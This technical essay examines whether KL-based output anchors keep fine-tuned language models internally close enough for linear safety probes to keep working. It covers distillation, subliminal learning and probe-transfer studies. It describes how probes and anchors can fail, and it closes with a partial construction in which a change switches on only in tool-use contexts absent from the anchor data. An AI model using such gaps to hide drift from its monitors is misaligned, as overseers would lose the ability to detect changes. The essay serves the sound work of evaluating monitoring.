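Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while their last layers are far from linearly equivalent.

A version of their construction with four tokens and two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. The reference model's unembeddings lie on a circle of radius $\rho$, with "cat" at the top, "dog" on the right, "car" at the bottom and "bus" on the left. In each context, $f(x)$ is a vector of length 1 pointing toward the correct next token, so it points up when that token is "cat". A second model swaps "dog" and "car", putting "dog" at the bottom and "car" on the right. Its representations of the contexts where these tokens are correct move with them.

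Both models give the right token a logit of $\rho$ in every context and differ only on unlikely tokens. In a "cat" context, the reference model gives "dog" a logit of 0 and "car" a logit of $-\rho$, and the second model swaps these two values. The KL divergence falls from 0.13 at $\rho = 3$ to 0.00045 at $\rho = 10$ because both models put nearly all their probability on the right token as $\rho$ grows, leaving almost none for the tokens on which they differ.

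No linear map turns the reference model's last layer into the second model's. In the reference model, "cat" contexts and "car" contexts have opposite vectors, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second model they are at right angles.

Even a refitted linear probe cannot fully separate the classes in the second model. In the reference model, a diagonal line separates the animals from the vehicles. In the second model, the animals are at the top and bottom and the vehicles are on the left and right, so no straight line separates them, and the best linear probe gets three of the four groups right. A nonlinear probe can still recover the distinction.

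The general construction starts from unembeddings of equal length $\rho$ and contexts whose representations are each closest in direction to one token's unembedding. Permuting the unembeddings gives a second model, in which each representation keeps its length and its angle to the unembedding of its most likely token. For a suitable permutation, no linear map relates the two sets of representations, yet increasing $\rho$ makes the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

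Nielsen and colleagues measure the remaining similarity with the mean canonical correlation. They find the weighted sums of the two models' activations, one for each model, that correlate most strongly, repeat the search in the remaining directions, and average the correlations. The average is 1 when the two representations are linearly equivalent. In a simulated pair of models, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

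### Whether trained networks end up this way

The construction proves that such pairs exist, but training might never produce one. Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They made the last layer two-dimensional so that they could plot the representations. Images of the same class formed clusters, and some pairs of classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run. Other clusters changed places between runs, so that the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run and between the automobiles and the horses in another. These two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

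This resembles the permutation in the proof, but the two classifiers' outputs were not close. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1 in either order, higher than for the simulated pair at $\rho = 3$. The experiment shows that equally good models can have different last layers, but not that training produces such differences in models with nearly equal outputs. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, so each cluster has only a couple of near neighbours, and chance partly determines which ones.

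A second experiment suggests that larger networks are more consistent. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. The wider networks had more similar outputs, by a measure based on log-probabilities, and more similar last layers. Both also varied less from run to run. Because the outputs and the last layers became more similar together, the experiment doesn't show how similar the last layers would be at a fixed distance between the outputs.

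### Logit distance

In the four-token example the logits of the two models move further apart as $\rho$ grows, even though the KL divergence shrinks. This suggests comparing logits directly. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues first subtract from each context's logits their average, because the softmax ignores a constant added to all of them. With $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ for the two models' centred logits, the squared logit distance is

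$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \big(u_y(x) - u'_y(x)\big)^2$$

Two logits differ by $\rho$ in every context of the four-token example, so the squared logit distance is $2\rho^2$. It rises from 18 at $\rho = 3$ to 200 at $\rho = 10$.

A small logit distance does guarantee similar last layers. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the mean canonical correlation is at least

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu}$$

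where $\mu$ is the smallest variance of the reference model's logits along any of the $m$ directions in which they vary. In the four-token example, with the four kinds of context equally common, $\mu$ is $\rho^2$ and $m$ is 2. The guarantee is therefore $1 - 2\rho^2/2\rho^2 = 0$, which is no guarantee at all. (The actual correlation is 0.5, since one direction survives the swap and the other does not.) The formula also shows where the guarantee is weak in general. If the unembeddings barely read some direction, $\mu$ is small, and even a modest logit distance allows that direction to change completely.

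Canonical correlation has a blind spot, because it compares only the last layers and ignores how the unembeddings read them. Nielsen and colleagues give an example in which one model rotates its representations one way and its unembeddings the other way. The canonical correlation is 1 for both, but the models predict different labels. They therefore define a second measure of dissimilarity that uses the linear map $A$ computed from the unembeddings. It asks how far $f(x)$ is from $A f'(x)$, averaged over the possible choices of tokens for $L$. This measure is zero only when the outputs are equal, and it is at most

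$$\sqrt{\frac{2m}{k-1}}\;\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of any such $L$, the least that it can stretch a vector. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens the square root is about 0.29, but $\sigma_{\min}$ may be extremely small, since it is the worst case over an astronomical number of token sets.

The result most relevant to monitoring concerns linear probes for concepts. If a linear probe recovers a concept's probabilities exactly from the reference model, then some linear probe recovers them from the other model with an error, measured in KL divergence, of at most a constant times the squared logit distance. This second probe may differ from the original. The proof constructs it by writing the original probe's weights as a combination of the reference model's unembeddings and taking the same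 combination of the other model's unembeddings. If the unembedding matrix was frozen during training, the two probes are identical, so a developer would have a guarantee for the probe already in use, as long as it is applied to the last layer and the logit distance is small.

### What KL divergence says about logits

An output anchor controls KL divergence, which can be small even when the logit distance is large, so these guarantees don't generally apply to it. Nielsen and colleagues give the example of two models that assign a rare outcome the probabilities $\tau$ and $\tau^2$. If $\tau$ is one in a million, the log-probabilities differ by 13.8 (191 when squared), but the KL divergence is only 0.000013. As $\tau$ shrinks, the KL divergence goes to zero while the difference in log-probability grows without limit.

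The situation improves if no probability in either model is ever below some $\tau$. For $\tau$ less than 1/3, Nielsen and colleagues prove that

$$2\,\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Swapping the models doesn't change the logit distance, so this holds for forward and reverse KL.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 0.00001. The factor in front of the KL divergence is then about 53 million, so a KL divergence of 0.001 allows a squared logit distance of about 53,000. For the limit to be 1, the KL divergence would have to be below 0.00000002.

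Even these figures are too favourable, because all 100,000 probabilities can be at least 0.00001 only if they are all equal. A language model that concentrates probability on a few tokens gives most tokens far less. If a token's logit is 25 below the top token's, its probability is at most $e^{-25}$, or about one in 70 billion. With a $\tau$ this small, the inequality adds almost nothing to the limit set by the floor itself. The floor $\tau$ confines each log-probability to a range of width $|\log \tau|$, so the squared logit distance can't exceed $k(\log \tau)^2$ whatever the KL divergence is. The inequality improves on this only when the KL divergence is below $k\tau/4$, which is about 0.0000003 for $k = 100{,}000$ and $\tau = e^{-25}$.

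A better proof would not help much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\tau$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A model with a KL divergence of 0.001 may have an undistorted last layer, but the KL divergence alone can't guarantee it.

Freezing the unembedding matrix removes the linear map but not this problem. In the four-token reference model with $\rho = 10$ and fixed unembeddings, moving the representation in a "cat" context sideways by 0.3, from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.3, 1)$, raises the logit for "dog" from 0 to 3 and lowers the logit for "bus" from 0 to $-3$. "Cat" still has a logit of 10, so the KL divergence is only 0.0008. In a context where the model has no preference, its representation is $(0, 0)$ and every token has probability 0.25. The same sideways move there makes "dog" by far the most likely token, and the KL divergence is 1.7, about 2,000 times as much.

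For small changes $\delta$ in $f(x)$ there is a general formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[g(y)\big]\, \delta$$

The covariance is taken over tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. When the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, the covariance is close to zero and $\delta$ adds almost nothing to the anchor's penalty. An output anchor therefore constrains the last layer most where several different continuations are plausible. Within a single context, it constrains only the directions that distinguish the plausible tokens.

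### Distillation with KL and with logits

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference between the two measures through distillation. They trained teacher networks on labelled data and then trained student networks to reproduce the teachers' outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from their teacher, while others minimised either the absolute or the squared difference in logits. On each of three datasets, they trained five teachers, and five students of each kind per teacher.

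The synthetic data were points along spirals in seven classes, and the networks had a two-dimensional last layer. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and its networks had a 50-dimensional last layer. The third dataset, SUB, contains generated images of birds from 33 species, and each image has one of 33 altered attributes, such as crest colour. The SUB teachers learned to identify both species and attribute from a ten-dimensional last layer, but the students learned only from the teachers' species probabilities.

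| | KL student | Absolute logit difference | Squared logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: mean canonical correlation with teacher | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic: KL divergence from teacher | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100: mean canonical correlation with teacher | 0.515 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| CIFAR-100: KL divergence from teacher | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| SUB: mean canonical correlation with teacher | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
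| SUB: KL divergence from teacher | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| SUB: accuracy of a linear classifier for the attribute | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The KL students identified bird species slightly more accurately than their teachers (93% against 91.5%). But linear classifiers trained on the students' last layers recovered the bird attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers and 3% for guessing. This is worse than the original probe failing, because even a probe refitted to the student failed.

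One reason may be that naming the species needs only a small part of what the teacher encodes. Nielsen and colleagues varied the size of the students' last layer. With three dimensions, KL students matched the teacher's accuracy in naming species, while logit-matching students needed at least six. The extra dimensions helped the logit-matching students encode attributes but made almost no difference to the KL students.

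In theory, a student can be very close to its teacher in KL divergence and still have a different last layer. The comparisons on two of the three datasets don't fully match this case, because the students trained with KL divergence were not very close to their teachers. On the synthetic data, their KL divergence from their teachers was at least seven times that of the students that matched logits, and on the bird data (SUB) it was about four times. Some of the difference in their last layers may reflect a worse match between the outputs.

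CIFAR-100 gives the cleanest comparison, because all three kinds of student had about the same KL divergence from the teacher, around 1.3. Matching logits still raised the correlation from 0.515 to about 0.77. But a divergence of 1.3 is large, so this result applies to students that copy their teachers loosely. None of the three datasets includes two groups of students that both have a very small KL divergence.

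The students' starting weights also limit how far these results apply to fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 the teacher was a ResNet50 and the student a ResNet18, a smaller network that can't start from the teacher's weights. On the other two datasets the teachers and students had the same architecture. Nielsen and colleagues describe repeated student runs with different random seeds, and mention no student that began as a copy of its teacher. The students apparently had to learn their last layers from scratch, guided only by the teacher's outputs. A model fine-tuned with an output anchor starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so it already has the right representation and only has to keep it.

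### Matching logits in an output anchor

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that "if representational similarity matters, KL is the wrong loss", and that a loss based on logit distance is better. For a fixed-pool anchor, this would mean replacing the KL divergence at each position with the squared difference between the two models' centred logits.

The two penalties treat unlikely tokens differently. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the trained model's logit for a token is the difference between the two models' probabilities, $p_\theta(y) - p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. If both probabilities are below one in a million, the gradient's magnitude is too, however far apart the logits are. The gradient of the squared logit difference is twice the difference in logits, however likely the token is, so this penalty still constrains directions of the last layer that affect only unlikely tokens.

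Logit matching may not always be desirable. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's scores for unlikely labels may be noise, which the student would then learn to reproduce. This is a serious concern for language models, because nearly all of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary are implausible in most contexts, and together they would dominate the penalty. Matching them could also make the anchor interfere more with the new task. Nielsen and colleagues have not tested the method on language models, and say that systematic experiments are needed to see how it affects the training of larger models.

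Logit matching makes most sense when only the teacher's outputs are available. A developer who fine-tunes a model has the whole reference model and can penalise changes in activations directly. If the unembedding matrix is frozen, logit matching already penalises changes in the last layer's activations, because the difference in centred logits is a fixed linear function of $f'(x) - f(x)$. For changes of the same size, the penalty is larger in directions that affect the centred logits more, and this weighting may not suit the probe.

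Another advantage of the direct penalty is that it can apply at any layer. The guarantees for matching outputs cover only the last layer, even when the logits match perfectly. They therefore don't cover the harmfulness probes of Libon and colleagues, which read layer 19 of 32-layer models. Such a layer can change while the last layer stays the same, and the exact symmetries of the earlier layers are only some of the ways this can happen. Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding theory for intermediate layers as an open problem.

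## Why fine-tuned models usually stay close to the reference model inside

Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights, so at first the two models are identical at every layer. This is the best reason to expect a probe trained on the reference model to keep working after fine-tuning. The effect of an output anchor is harder to judge, because a model can also stay close to the reference if training was short or made only small updates.

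### Which weight changes the penalty resists

Let $\theta_0$ be the reference model's weights and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the trained model's. For a context $x$ and a token $y$, let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. To first order, the change $\delta$ alters this log-probability by $g \cdot \delta$. The average of these alterations over tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1:

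$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, g = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The KL divergence therefore has no first-order term. By the same argument, the average second derivative of the log-probability is minus the average of $g g^\top$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F\, \delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[ g g^\top \big]$$

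$F$ is the Fisher information matrix on the anchor data. Since $\delta^\top F \delta$ is the average of $(g \cdot \delta)^2$, the penalty is half the mean squared change in log-probability. If $F\delta = 0$, the change alters no log-probability on the anchor data to first order, and the penalty doesn't limit it.

Forward and reverse KL share an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1, the approximation gives 0.00045 and the exact forward KL is 0.00044. If fine-tuning instead lowers the probability to 0.6, the approximation gives 0.14, but the exact values are 0.226 for forward KL and 0.311 for reverse KL.

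The two-unit network that computes $x_1 + x_2$ has six weights, four into the hidden layer and two out of it. They affect the output only through the coefficients on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $F$ penalises movement in only two of the six dimensions of weight space. Moving the weights in one of the other four directions begins to rotate the hidden layer, and moving them in another begins to collapse it.

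A small pool of anchor data also leaves most directions in a large model's weight space unpenalised. If the unembedding matrix is frozen, the output at one position depends on the other weights only through the last layer's activations, say 4,096 numbers, so each position adds at most 4,096 penalised directions. A pool of 800 exchanges with 200 tokens each has 160,000 positions, and so penalises at most 655 million directions. In a model with seven billion trainable weights, more than six billion directions remain unpenalised. LoRA trains far fewer weights, often tens of millions, so this count doesn't guarantee any unpenalised directions, although $F$ may still be tiny along many directions.

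Training doesn't necessarily move the weights along a direction the anchor leaves free, because the task's gradient may be small there. Suppose that gradient has a constant component $a$ along some direction, and the anchor's penalty for a movement of size $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\lambda s^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the KL divergence in that direction. The task's gradient and the penalty's gradient balance at $s = a/(\beta\lambda)$. But plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot move further than $\eta T a$ in $T$ steps, so the movement is roughly the smaller of the two. With a step size of $10^{-5}$ and 500 steps, the anchor is the tighter limit only where $\beta\lambda$ exceeds 200. Doubling $\beta$ halves the movement where $\beta\lambda$ is well above 200, but has almost no effect where it is well below 200, because the step size and number of steps set the limit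 there.

### Imitating a teacher from a shared start

An output anchor trains the model to imitate the reference model, so research on imitation can show what the anchor can pull back toward the reference. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher model to prefer a particular animal, then trained a student on number sequences generated by the teacher, after filtering out any mention of the animal. The student came to prefer the animal too, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about students that start from the same weights as the teacher.

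*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the theorem's one-step core, which also follows from the Fisher approximation. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, and the student is still at $\theta_0$. The student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some set of inputs. To leading order the step is $\eta F \Delta$, and its dot product with the teacher's displacement is

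$$\Delta \cdot (\eta F \Delta) = \eta\, \Delta^\top F \Delta \;\ge\; 0$$

This holds for any inputs, including those unrelated to the teacher's new trait. The student moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's fine-tuning has changed the outputs on those inputs to first order, and it never moves away.

With an output anchor, the reference model stays at $\theta_0$ while training moves the other model's weights away by $\delta$. The anchor's gradient step is $-\eta\beta F\delta$, and its dot product with $\delta$ is never positive, so a small enough step never increases the distance between the two models' weights. This is a good argument for the anchor, because anchoring on a benign pool can reduce changes that matter mainly in other contexts, provided those changes affect the outputs on the pool even slightly.

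But some parts of the model can move further from the reference even as the total distance shrinks. Suppose the model's output on the pool is $w_1 - 2w_2$ and the two weights have drifted from their reference values by 1 and 0.1. The output is off by 0.8. Minimising the squared error restores the output by changing the drifts to 0.84 and 0.42. The total distance falls from 1.005 to 0.94, but $w_2$ is now about four times as far from its reference value. If a concept's representation depends mainly on $w_2$, the anchor has increased its drift.

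For large changes, even the total distance can grow. Take a model with one weight $w$ and output $w^2$, whose reference value is $w = 1$. If training moves the weight to 0.5, matching the reference output brings it back to 1. If training moves it to $-0.5$, the same procedure takes it to $-1$, where the outputs match perfectly but the weight is further from its reference value than before. The theorem assumes that outputs respond to the weights in the same way throughout, which is roughly true only near the start. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* also points out that the theorem covers only the student's first update. In its experiments, transfer grew and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared start.

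Tang and colleagues measured the effect of the shared start in Pythia-160M, a small open language model available in versions with different initial weights and training data orders. They trained many students on numbers from teachers that favored a particular animal, then counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When initial weights and data order both differed, 19% met it, and their median gain was 0.8 points. A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes imitation far more effective.

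Another experiment by Tang and colleagues is very close to an on-policy anchor. The student continued excerpts of ordinary text, and the loss was the reverse KL divergence from the teacher over the full vocabulary. They screened out text that mentioned the animal, and the preference still transferred. Training on a few hundred distinct samples, each reused several times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 samples did. However, much of the preference transferred through the teacher's slightly raised probabilities for the animal's name and similar words. When the loss used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing 43 animal names from the comparison sharply reduced transfer.

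The transferred preference seems to have a simple internal form. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer mainly to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. This suggests that matching outputs on unrelated text can set an internal direction, at least when the two models start from the same weights. But the paper also reports that plain gradient descent fails to produce the vector, which fits poorly with the theorem, because the theorem describes plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs.

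### Weaker and stronger anchors

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined what an anchor does in practice by training the same model several times and varying only $\beta$. This was part of a study of four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on competition mathematics and on programming, then tested it on 15 dimensions of behaviour unrelated to either task, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and instruction following.

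Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, up or down. Elcock and colleagues repeated the training with an output anchor for two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The anchor used reverse KL over the full vocabulary, computed on the task's own examples. Each row of the table covers the same 112 combinations of model, task and score.

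| $\beta$ | Mean absolute shift (points) | Clearly shifted | Equivalent to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

"Equivalent" here means that a statistical test ruled out a shift of more than 5 points. The results for the remaining combinations were too uncertain to classify.

Every row used the same starting weights, training data, learning rate and number of passes over the data, so the anchor very probably caused the reduction, although each setting was run only once. The anchor reduced beneficial shifts as well as harmful ones. Because the penalty applied to the task's own texts, it also hindered learning the task, and some of the reduction may have come from the model learning less mathematics and programming.

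The evidence on representations is more limited. For seven of the behaviours, Elcock and colleagues measured the difference between class averages that gives the concept direction, and divided its length in the trained model by its length in the reference model. For refusal in Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, this ratio was 0.87 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.92 at higher values of $\beta$. The classes had moved slightly closer together, and a stronger anchor partly prevented this.

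A developer can't infer from this ratio that the original probe still works. A rotation preserves lengths, so rotating the two-unit network by 90 degrees would give a ratio of 1, even though the original probe could no longer detect the concept. A ratio below 1 is also hard to interpret. If all activations shrink by 13%, the ratio is 0.87, but a refitted probe can separate the classes as well as before.

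Changes in this ratio correlated with changes in behaviour across checkpoints and models, with a magnitude of 0.57 for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems and 0.95 for power-seeking. Heavier training could explain part of this correlation, since it tends to change both behaviour and activations.

Benchmark scores can also recover without the activations returning to where they were. In some supervised runs, behaviours such as sycophancy worsened early in training and then partly recovered, while the distance between the trained and reference models' representations kept growing. A developer who checks only the final benchmark scores would miss this. But these runs had no anchor, and two models with the same benchmark score can have quite different output probabilities. The result therefore doesn't show how far activations drift when an anchor keeps the output probabilities close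 to the reference model's.

### Probes that survived without a known anchor

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had only been pretrained, and applied them unchanged to two much more heavily trained successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1.

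The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompt absent from its training data, and measured the angle by which the difference-of-averages direction had rotated.

| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled | Rotation | AUROC on chat model | Rotation |
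|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The original probes lost almost nothing. On a second set of prompts from other sources, AUROC changed by between $-0.015$ and $+0.053$.

Simple geometry explains part of this. If each class forms a round Gaussian cloud and the direction between them rotates by an angle $\theta$, the original probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation that a refitted probe would find. On the distilled Llama model, a refitted probe scored 0.930, and a rotation of 35.1 degrees should reduce that to about 0.886. The original probe scored 0.897. All four probes kept more of the separation on the distilled models than the angle predicts (88% to 98%, compared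 with a predicted 82% to 86%). Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the probe's output. Refitted probes also did better on every successor than the original probe had done on its base model, so training had made the classes slightly easier to separate.

Under distillation, 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated about as much as the harmfulness direction, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

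The most plausible explanation for why the probes survived on the distilled models is that these models and their base models share a starting point. An anchor is unlikely to be the reason, because DeepSeek made the distilled models by supervised fine-tuning alone and Tsatsos mentions no KL penalty. The training was also heavy enough to change the activations. In an earlier run of the project, the average cosine between a distilled model's activations and its base model's on the same prompt was between 0.79 and 0.96. Tsatsos cites supporting evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Their directions for detecting the trigger worked across models with the same base, but not across different bases.

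Starting from the reference model doesn't always keep a fine-tuned model close to it inside. Tsatsos also cites work by Kissane and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts. For Mistral 7B, a dictionary learned on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's next-word prediction performance, almost as much as one learned on the chat model itself (99.01%). But for the first 2B version of Google's Gemma, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

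The probes' default thresholds did not transfer to the distilled models, so a deployed monitor could raise many more false alarms even if its AUROC barely changed. Tsatsos applied each probe at its default threshold to benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

He and Hu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with and without an anchor on its outputs in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, a study of how models learn from examples in the prompt. They trained for 5,000 steps on a broad mixture of instructions and measured how much the attention at the last token changes when the labels on the prompt's examples are shuffled. The change was 0.516 in the pretrained model and 0.500 after full fine-tuning with no auxiliary loss. It also stayed near 0.5 with the anchor, so in this case there was little drift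 for the anchor to prevent.

An earlier pilot run by He and Hu, also without an anchor, ended very differently, with the attention measure falling to about 0.20. It had the same number of steps but used five times the peak learning rate and a narrower, domain-specific set of instructions. Because the learning rate and the data changed together, we can't tell which of them mattered. But the run shows that starting from the pretrained weights isn't enough to keep an internal quantity in place.

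### Reinforcement learning runs that changed little

Models trained by reinforcement learning often stay much closer to the reference model than models trained on worked solutions. Elcock and colleagues also trained all four of their models with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. An automatic checker scored the answers. Behaviour shifted by a mean of 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for supervised fine-tuning, and the concept directions stayed close to their original lengths.

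These runs included an output anchor, but there are reasons to doubt that it was the main thing keeping the models close to the reference inside. Its $\beta$ was 0.005, a tenth of the weakest setting in the supervised runs, and that setting had reduced the mean shift only from 4.68 to 4.26 points. The two losses have different scales, so this comparison is rough. The reinforcement learning runs also had less room to change the weights. Elcock and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run roughly limits how far any weight can move. On mathematics this sum was 0.00075 for reinforcement learning and about 0.0035 for supervised fine-tuning. On programming the two sums were 0.001 and about 0.0021.

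The training texts differed too. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of solutions written by someone else, which may be quite unlikely under the model, while GRPO reweights answers the model already gives. Elcock and colleagues did not vary $\beta$ in the reinforcement learning runs, so their results can't separate the effect of the anchor from the effects of the lower learning rate, fewer steps, or the use of the model's own answers.

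*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines such changes feature by feature. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They then fitted one sparse autoencoder to the pooled activations of all 13 checkpoints, including the starting model, so that each feature referred to the same direction in every checkpoint. Finally, they compared each feature's mean activation before and after training.

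Only about ten features changed substantially. Du and colleagues also fitted separate autoencoders at several depths of the 28-layer model. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20 and 0.060 at layer 27. The small changes in the middle layers are encouraging for a developer whose probe reads one of them. The features that grew stronger were mostly for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical markup, and those that weakened included some for the content of the problems.

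Unlike a ratio of lengths, a fixed dictionary can detect a rotation, because each feature still measures activation along its original direction. But the dictionary in this study left more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and its features would miss changes in that part. A feature's mean activation can also stay the same while the feature fires on different texts. By the last checkpoint, about 28% of the set of active features had turned over. The absolute sizes of the changes are also hard to interpret, since Du and colleagues elsewhere give a change of 0.47 for a single feature, so the comparison between depths is more informative than the small numbers.

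Du and colleagues report no KL coefficient, so we can't tell from their study whether an anchor kept the changes small. The training schedule probably helped keep them small. About 86% of the total growth in features happened in the first 50 steps, and performance later plateaued because the learning rate decayed over the run. When they restarted from the plateau with a constant learning rate and trained for another 2,000 steps, performance began to rise again.

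Tsatsos had planned to include reinforcement learning in his comparison of probes, so he did a preliminary run on public checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. On the XSTest prompts, the average cosine between the old and new activations was at least 0.9998, and the original probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. He left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes. Similarly, a developer who finds that an original probe still works after a short run with an anchor can't credit the anchor, since the probe might have worked just as well without it. A second run with $\beta = 0$ and the same learning rate, data and number of steps would show whether the anchor made a difference.

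## Contexts missing from the anchor data

A fixed-pool anchor limits only the average change in a model's outputs on that pool. If a developer trains an agent and anchors it on short chat exchanges, the pool leaves out the contexts where training changes the outputs most. Some protection carries over to those contexts because chat and agentic work use the same weights, but experimental results conflict on how much.

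### What a small average allows

Suppose the pool contains several types of context, where type $c$ makes up a share $q_c$ of the pool and has an average divergence $D_c$. Before multiplication by $\beta$, the penalty is

$$\sum_c q_c D_c$$

If the developer accepts a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) and every other type matches exactly, a type that makes up 0.1% of the pool can diverge by 10 nats. A token with a probability near 1 under the reference model could fall to a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A type absent from the pool can diverge by any amount.

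If the penalty averages over token positions, even a pool made entirely of agentic transcripts can give little weight to the agent's actions, because they may take up few of those positions. In the web-agent corpus of *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), written rationales account for about 88% of the characters the model trains on and actions for about 9%. If all the divergence fell on the actions, a mean of 0.01 nats would allow about 0.11 nats there. Most of an action is also predictable formatting, so the divergence could fall on even fewer tokens. If one token in a thousand decides whether the agent deletes a file, the same mean would allow that token to diverge by 10 nats.

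These are upper limits, and how close training gets to them depends on how strongly the task loss drives change. Forward KL is a cross-entropy up to a constant, so if the task loss is also a cross-entropy, the combined loss is lowest when the output distribution is a weighted average of the two target distributions.

Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in a certain type of context, and the task consists entirely of such contexts, with "no" always the target. If the anchor pool also consists entirely of these contexts and $\beta$ is 16, the value used in Libon and colleagues' runs on Mistral 7B, the best probability for "yes" is $16 \times 0.9 / 17 \approx 0.85$. If these contexts make up only 0.1% of the pool, the anchor's effective strength there is 0.016 and the best probability is $0.016 \times 0.9 / 1.016 \approx 0.014$, so the model reverses its answer. The divergence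 in each such context is 3.5 nats, but together they add only 0.0035 to the mean over the pool.

### A change that switches on only with tools

A network can confine a change to the contexts missing from the anchor data if some feature distinguishes them from the contexts included in it. Tool specifications, file listings and long histories of results are easy to recognise, and ordinary chat contains none of them.

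Let $m$ be a feature that equals 1 when the context contains a tool specification and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be a concept direction of length 1. Ignoring normalisation, two ReLU neurons can compute

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot h + km - k), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-v \cdot h + km - k)$$

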